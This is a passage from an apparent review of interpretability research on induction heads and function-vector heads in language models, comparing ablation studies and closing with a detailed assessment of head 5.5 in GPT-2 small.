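*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on a rule of the form ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding a function vector to the residual stream raised this to 86%, while random vectors of the same size gave only 0.5%. Removing nine heads that help to produce the answer reduced accuracy with the vector to 13%. The vector can therefore specify the rule, but the model needs other heads to apply it.

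Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

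They then removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, using mean ablation, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select heads. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads lowered it most.

Some heads score high on both the induction and function-vector measures, so a repeat of the experiment removed induction heads but kept any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

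The loss measure gave the opposite ranking. Yin and Steinhardt computed the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens on 10,000 texts. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had about as much effect as removing random heads.

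*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same reversal in three more models and measured the damage at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions more than removing induction heads did. The damage from removing function-vector heads then stayed roughly level, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels most of the level damage and keeps the growing damage, so a measure that does this can make function-vector heads look unimportant even when removing them worsens predictions throughout the text.

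### Where the findings conflict

Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads fundamental to few-shot learning, whereas Yin and Steinhardt find that they contribute little. Yet both studies found that removing the highest-scoring induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Their results diverge only when Yin and Steinhardt leave function-vector heads in place, which Crosbie and Shutova did not do. Model size cannot easily explain the difference. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less in larger models, but Crosbie and Shutova found large effects in models bigger than any of the 12 that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

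The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Crosbie and Shutova used classification tasks in which the correct answer is normally a label that appears in the examples, so a head can copy it. Many tasks in the collection Yin and Steinhardt drew on, such as antonyms, have answers that are usually not in the prompt. Separating tasks by whether the answer appears in the prompt would test this explanation.

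Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score selects heads that raise the probability of correct answers on few-shot tasks, which is very close to what the experiment then measures, while the induction score only requires a head to attend to the right place in random text. Using different tasks for selection and evaluation reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

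The safeguard also means that when a head scores highly on both measures, its contribution is attributed to function vectors. If a head improves few-shot answers by doing induction, it may get a high function-vector score as a result. The experimenters would then keep it when they removed induction heads, and its contribution would not count as induction. The experiment shows that larger models can do few-shot tasks without the induction heads that are not also leading function-vector heads, but not that induction doesn't matter.

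The two types may not be fully distinct, either. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads through training and found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, but also consider that these heads may be polysemantic and perform both functions. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* cites earlier work in which function-vector heads largely overlapped with heads for symbolic induction, which is induction over abstract roles instead of particular tokens. Some function-vector heads would therefore count as induction heads if induction were described broadly enough.

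*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected function-vector heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the answers in the examples, and found that some of them work against the correct answer. Removing the helpful and opposing heads together measures only their net effect, which may be much smaller than the effect of the helpful heads alone.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads during training. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text. With the same computing budget, they trained models of the same sizes on text mixed with short snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice. At first, a snippet came before about half of the texts, and this share fell to zero by the end of training.

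At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets produced strong induction heads in earlier layers. The snippets did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy, and at a billion parameters the model trained only on ordinary text did best on tasks from the collection that Yin and Steinhardt used. Higher scores on repeated random tokens therefore did not make the models better at few-shot learning.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. The table gives the percentage change in few-shot performance.

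| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that the models trained only on ordinary text rely more on their induction heads, and that the snippets may have produced redundant ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The models have 12 to 24 heads per layer, so "the top 2% in each layer" means one head from every layer, or 4–8% of all heads. In the models trained on ordinary text, most of these were not induction heads, since only 3 of 12 had a positive induction score in the smallest model, and 7 of 30 and 12 of 30 in the other two. In the smallest model, removing random heads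 also improved performance by 17%, so differences of that size may be noise.

### Copying tokens and copying meaning

Even when a model is copying text, its reliance on induction heads depends on whether the text has a meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, which may consist of several tokens.

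To find heads that carry whole words, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens appears twice, with a word such as "waxwing" after the first copy. The tokenizer splits this word into "w", "ax" and "wing". At the end of the second copy, a token induction head should make "w" more likely as the next token. A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one position later. The researchers took each head's output at the end of the second copy and inserted it into a prompt where different tokens had replaced the entire first half, including "waxwing". If "ax" became more likely after "w", the head had probably supplied information about the whole word. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

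The two rankings had little overlap in any of the four models tested, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before copying a word, token induction heads tend to attend to its first token, while concept induction heads tend to attend to its last. A prefix-matching score counts only attention to the first token, so it can miss a concept induction head.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform, and removed the highest-ranked heads of each type. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

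| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Large drop |

Two of the other models behaved similarly, though in Pythia-6.9B the effects of removing token induction heads were less clear.

The researchers also asked models to copy whole passages after removing 32 token induction heads. Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would normally have copied word for word, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", leaving out "not without pleasure" and moving a phrase about a "fiery orb" closer to the start. Llama-3-8B rewrote a program's loop as a more compact expression intended to do the same thing. Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because this made the paraphrasing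 visible without completely stopping the models from copying. The examples therefore show that paraphrasing can happen, but not how often.

Ablating token induction heads on repeated random tokens can exaggerate how much a model relies on them in ordinary text. Random tokens have no meaning as a sequence, so concept induction heads cannot compensate for the loss. In English, the model can often use either type, so an experimenter who removes only one may wrongly conclude that the model does not use it. Removing both types together would test whether each compensates for the loss of the other.

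Concept induction heads and function-vector heads also supply different information. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word. A model that learns to translate from a few examples needs both kinds of information, so there may be no single answer to which type of head "drives" few-shot learning.

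### Self-repair and broad damage

An ablation can make an important head look unimportant because of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing one. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and removing it causes later heads to add 2 more. The logit falls by only 1, a third of the head's contribution.

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in GPT-2 small on the sentence in which Mary gives a bottle of milk to John. They removed the three name movers, the heads that copy "John" to the output, and measured how each later head's contribution changed. If a head contributes $x_c$ to the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary" before the ablation, and $y_c$ after it, then its share of the self-repair is

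$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the later components they measured. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which suppress copying, accounted for 39%. With the name movers gone, the model predicted "John" less strongly, so these heads had less to suppress. The 39% is a share of the compensation in this one task. It does not mean that ablations hide 39% of a head's importance.

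Backup heads also contributed. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend more to the name and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain how the backup heads detect the change.

Self-repair is also likely to affect ablations of induction heads. On repeated random tokens, removing these heads should leave head 10.7 with less to suppress, so the predicted token's logit would fall by less than the induction heads had added. Researchers can check for this by measuring both an induction head's direct contribution to the logits and the total effect of removing it, and by removing suspected backups at the same time.

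An ablation can also make a head seem more important for a function than it is, by damaging the model more broadly. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, reports that removing five heads chosen for arithmetic in Mistral-7B lowered the log-probability of the correct arithmetic answer by 0.951 and that of correct answers in another category by 0.953. Most of the damage came from one head in the first layer, which someone testing only arithmetic might have called an arithmetic head.

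Removing random heads as a control helps detect broad damage, but the choice of random heads matters. Crosbie and Shutova chose them from the same layers as the heads being tested, since heads in some layers may be more important for everything the model does. Bajaj and colleagues chose theirs from outside the 300 heads with the highest induction scores. This keeps strong induction heads out of the control group but may give it a different mix of layers.

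Bajaj and colleagues also use a mean ablation that replaces a head's attention scores, rather than its output, with the mean. If all the scores are equal, the head attends evenly to all earlier tokens, so its output still depends on the text.

### Four kinds of evidence

Even a selective ablation does not show what a head contributes. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence about this and tests whether they agree.

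- *Necessity:* removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
- *Readable information:* a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task the prompt contains.
- *Repair in the same prompt:* after an ablation, restoring the head's original output at certain positions undoes the damage.
- *Transfer to another prompt:* inserting the head's output into a prompt with a different task makes the model perform the original task.

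Quirke applied these tests to prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find candidates, Quirke removed heads and scored them by the damage to the target category minus the largest damage to any other category. A group of five heads passed this test cleanly in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and category, including those with a control category of factual questions.

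The evidence for time arithmetic in the Qwen model, for example, initially looks strong. The prompts ask what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which cuts its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest drop in any other category was 0.486.

The most important of the five was head 0.0. After removing it, Quirke restored its original output only at the prompt positions, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it only at the answer positions repaired 6%. The head therefore matters mainly while the model is reading the question, as one would expect if it helps the model recognise whether to add or subtract.

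The transfer test did not support this explanation. Suppose one prompt asks for the time two hours after 3:00, and another asks for the time two hours before 3:00. If head 0.0 signals that the model should add, then inserting its output from the "after" prompt into the "before" prompt should make the model favour 5:00 over 1:00. In Quirke's tests, such transfers raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209. But that answer rose by even more, 1.338, when both prompts required the same operation and differed only in other ways. The log-probabilities of unrelated and wrongly formatted answers rose as well. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt, and Quirke found no sign that it carries an instruction to add.

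Without the control, 1.209 would look like strong evidence for such an instruction, because it means the answer became more than three times as likely.

None of the heads or groups that Quirke tested for transfer passed cleanly. In Llama, for example, restoring head 0.5 repaired all the damage on questions about number properties, but transferring its output changed the log-probability of the other prompt's answer by only 0.001. Finding category information in a head's output was especially weak evidence. Classifiers identified the category from the selected heads' outputs with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the categories at least as well.

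The study has important gaps. Quirke ran the full transfer test, with controls, in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of computation. Each category had only 25 prompts, written to fixed templates. The tests covered only attention heads, so they could have missed an instruction to add that exists elsewhere in the model or is spread over several components.

The method may also have been unable to detect a transferable instruction when the prompt asks for something else. As a check, Quirke inserted a known function vector into prompts that did not specify a task, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector had no effect. The "before" prompt also states its task explicitly, so some of the failures may show only that a head's output cannot override the prompt.

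For an induction head, the transfer test needs a different prediction. Suppose the head's output at the second "cat" favours "sat", and an experimenter inserts it into a prompt where "dog" appears again after an earlier "dog barked". If the head copies tokens, the insertion should make "sat" more likely, not "barked", because the output contains the copied token rather than the procedure for finding it. An experimenter who expected the rule itself to transfer would wrongly conclude that the head had failed the test. Feucht and colleagues' test with "child" worked the same way, because their description predicted which word would transfer and which language would stay the same.

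## A worked judgement of one head in GPT-2 small

A paper might state, without further explanation, that head 5.5 of GPT-2 small is an induction head. Researchers have studied this head in several ways, so we can check the claim under each of its six readings.

### The scores

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence written twice. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were both among the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token. Adler and colleagues report prefix-matching scores of 0.93 for head 5.5 and 0.92 for head 6.9, close to the maximum of 1.

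That satisfies the behavioural definition. But heads 9.6 and 9.9 are also in the model's top tenth on both measures, and their prefix-matching scores of 0.44 and 0.45 are well above the 0.3 cut-off that Fittschen and colleagues used. These two heads are name movers, which copy the answer in the sentence about the milk, so the label covers heads with different functions.

### The indirect-object task

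The sentence about the milk is an example of indirect-object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of them. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability. "Mary's lead" below refers to this logit difference.

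They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are as follows.

1. At the first "went", previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.2 record that "John" came just before.
2. At the second "John", heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" itself.
3. At the final "to", four heads attend to the second "John" and pick up what the heads in step 2 wrote there. These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".
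4. Also at "to", the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) use this information in their queries. It steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Head 5.5 attends exactly as an induction head should. Literal induction would predict "went" after the second "John", but the next word is "gave". The head contributes to the right answer several words later, through two more groups of heads.

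To find this path, Wang and colleagues took each earlier head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only into the values of the S-inhibition heads. Doing this for any of four heads, including 5.5 and 6.9, significantly reduced Mary's lead.

They also measured how much 5.5 adds within the circuit. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, Mary's lead was 3.10. Removing the circuit's four induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and two weaker ones, 5.8 and 5.9) cut it to 0.97. Restoring 5.5 alone raised it to 2.12, recovering 54% of the drop. Restoring 6.9 alone raised it to 1.46, recovering 23%.

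These figures may not hold in the intact model, where other heads can compensate. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. The largest difference they found in Mary's lead was 3.09, almost as large as the lead itself, and two of the four groups they list include head 5.5.

The name movers, by contrast, contribute directly to the answer. When Wang and colleagues applied a name mover's OV circuit to the vector for a name, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 5.5 and 9.9 are therefore at different stages of one computation. Removing every head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 would remove both stages. If the model then failed the task, an experimenter could not tell from the result whether it could no longer identify the repeated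 name or could no longer copy the other one.

### What head 5.5 passes on

An induction head should pass on the identity of the token it attends to. In this task, the heads at the second "John" seem to convey where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with the same heads' outputs on altered sentences. When the alteration changed the position of the repeated name, the replacement caused at least 88% as much damage as a similar replacement in the S-inhibition heads. When it changed the names but kept their positions, the figure was less than 8%.

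Kissane and colleagues found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name first came before or after the word "and". They had suspected that it was the distance between the two occurrences of "John". They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from prompts with different names and extra filler text, which changed every distance but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". About 93% of the lead remained, measured against a baseline in which these outputs were zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Five other replacements for "and" left between 29% and 68%.

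Ordinary induction might be enough to produce this signal for one of the two word orders. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the token after the first "John" is "and". If head 5.5 attends to "and" and copies it, its output carries the information that the name came before "and", which later heads can use. Head 5.5 would then be doing ordinary induction, and only the way later heads use its output would be unusual.

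This explanation does not work as well for "Mary and John went", where the head attends to "went". The identity of "went" does not reveal that "and" came before "John", so the head would have to pass on more than that identity. These studies did not test whether it does. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads produce the signal, and the experiment with "and" changed whole layers, so it does not isolate head 5.5.

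### How head 5.5 finds the position

The same task provides evidence about mechanism. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect Mary's lead through the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". The two main ones were 4.11 and 2.2. On random tokens, these two also attend to the previous token more than any other heads do. Removing both from the circuit cut Mary's lead from 3.10 to 1.31. A similar search through the induction heads' queries found no significant effect.

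The two-head circuit predicts this result. Pointer arithmetic would have shown up in the queries, so the result counts against it, at least in these sentences. However, the experiment measured the effect on the final prediction, not whether head 5.5 stopped attending to the right token. Wang and colleagues also lacked time for the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had used to confirm matching and copying in small models.

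### One matching token or several

GPT-2 small has a second induction head, 5.1, in the same layer. Kissane and colleagues asked why a model would have several heads that seem to do the same thing. They looked at the ten autoencoder features most closely associated with each head and noticed that those of 5.1 were active mainly when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. This suggested that 5.1 specialises in long matches and 5.5 in short ones.

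They then tested this without the autoencoder, using random tokens with matching passages of different lengths. With one matching token, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the token after the earlier copy, while head 5.1 gave less than 0.3. With longer matches, 5.1's attention to that token rose above 0.7. Its direct contribution to the correct token's logit also rose sharply, while 5.5's stayed roughly constant.

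The standard test hides this difference, because nearly every match in a repeated random sequence is a long one.

A second experiment used real passages from the training distribution in which at least two tokens matched. Kissane and colleagues replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, which left a match of only one token. For example, if a passage contained "My cat ran" and later "My cat", the second phrase might become "lamp cat". Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction predicts ("ran" in this example) fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5's average was still 0.43 after the change.

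The description "finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts what followed it" is therefore a fair account of where 5.5 attends, but it is too broad for 5.1, which usually needs more than the current token to match. This fits the large change that Adler and colleagues saw in 5.1 when they repeated web text, since repetition creates long matches almost everywhere.

Every passage in the replacement experiment contained a match, so the experiment does not show how often 5.5 does induction. To measure that, Kissane and colleagues took a random sample of the training distribution and kept the positions where a head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to some token other than the start token. At these positions, 5.5 was mostly doing induction with a one-token match, and 5.1 was mostly doing induction with a longer one. The result generally held for other thresholds.

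This is the best evidence about what head 5.5 does in natural text, but it has three gaps.

- It starts from positions where the head attends strongly, so it shows what the head does when it is active. It does not show how often the head responds when a token recurs.
- Some one-token matches may be coincidences, especially for common words. A comparison with other tokens at the same distance, like Oskin's for Mistral-7B, would show how much this matters.
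- It measures attention, so it does not show whether the head raises the attended token's logit or how much the prediction changes.

### Departure from average attention

Adler and colleagues were not looking for induction when they studied the heads. They predict a head's output from which types of token are present, ignoring their order. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the prediction for the second "cat" divides the head's attention among the earlier tokens according to how much "cat" attends to each of them on average. It cannot give "sat" extra weight for having followed "cat" in this text.

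Write $A_t$ for the attention that the head gives to tokens of type $t$, and $v_t$ for what it copies from them. If $\hat{A}_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the corresponding predictions from the averages, the error splits into two parts:

$$z - \hat{z} = \sum_t (A_t - \hat{A}_t)\, v_t + \sum_t \hat{A}_t\, (v_t - \mu_t)$$

The first part is large when the head attends to unexpected tokens, and the second is large when the tokens carry unexpected content because earlier layers have added information from the context.

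To rank the heads, they averaged each head's real and predicted outputs over all occurrences of each current token $s$, and compared the directions of the two averages:

$$S = \mathrm{mean}_s \left[\, 1 - \cos\left(\bar{z}_s,\, \bar{\hat{z}}_s\right) \right]$$

They first subtracted the mean over token types from both averages. A head whose average behaviour depends only on token types scores near zero. The last two columns below show how much of the error on individual occurrences comes from each of its two sources.

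| Head | Role in the indirect-object circuit | Prefix matching | $S$ | Rank of 144 | From attention | From content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.93 | 0.288 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.92 | 0.257 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.45 | 0.262 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.44 | 0.260 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Head 5.5 is among the heads whose behaviour in web text depends most on context beyond token type, and this dependence comes more from where the head attends than from the content at those positions. For the name movers, more of it comes from content, although the difference is small for 9.9. The measure therefore gives some basis for separating two pairs of heads that the behavioural definition groups together.

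A high rank does not show that a head performs induction, though. The highest-ranked head in the model, 1.8, has a prefix-matching score of zero and seems to carry information about absolute position. Head 5.5's rank of 9th supports the claim that it uses context, but evidence that it does so for induction has to come from the other experiments.

The rank also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that induction heads are in the bottom third for departure from the prediction on individual occurrences in natural text. The results differ because of the order of averaging. A previous-token head departs widely from the prediction at any one position because it puts most of its attention on a single token. Over many occurrences of the same word, these errors largely cancel and the head falls towards the bottom of the ranking. For head 5.5, a systematic difference remains after averaging.

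### Verdicts on the six readings

In the table below, "untested" means that none of the three studies discussed here reports the necessary measurement.

| Reading | Evidence on head 5.5 | Verdict | Cheapest missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | High scores for matching and copying on random tokens; one matching token is enough | Supported | None |
| Occurrence | Where it attends strongly in sampled text, it mostly attends as induction predicts | Supported for attention; untested for copying | At those positions, measure its direct contribution to the attended token's logit |
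| Main function | The same sample, which counts attention and not effects on predictions | Untested | Run the illustrative induction test on web text, including effects through later layers |
| Only function | It helps the model choose "Mary", which never directly followed "John" | Refuted | Sort the cases of strong attention that are not induction, to look for unrelated functions |
| Mechanism | Heads 4.11 and 2.2 act through the induction heads' keys | Supported in indirect-object sentences; untested elsewhere | Remove the two heads' outputs from 5.5's keys in web text and see whether its attention moves |
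| Reliance | Restoring it to the reduced circuit raises Mary's lead from 0.97 to 2.12 | Supported for that task within the circuit; untested for in-context learning | Remove it from the intact model and compare the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, with other layer-5 heads as a control |

The fourth reading is refuted only in a narrow sense. In indirect-object sentences, 5.5 attends where an induction head would, and for one word order it may also write what an induction head would. The evidence therefore shows that the head affects predictions in a way the usual description does not cover, but not that it has a second, unrelated function. Kissane and colleagues consider most of the model's heads polysemantic, but they label 5.5 simply as an induction head. That label is based on ten features per head, which are too few to rule out another function.

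The verdict on the third reading is the most likely to change. If head 5.5 mostly attends to earlier successors when it is active, induction may well account for most of its effect. But the indirect-object task shows that later heads can use its output in other ways, and counting where the head attends doesn't measure how much of its total effect comes from those other uses.

A version of the original sentence that stays within this evidence would be:

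> On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 of GPT-2 small attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and raises that token's logit. In text like the model's training data, the head mostly attends to such tokens when it attends strongly. In indirect-object sentences, later heads use its output to avoid the repeated name.
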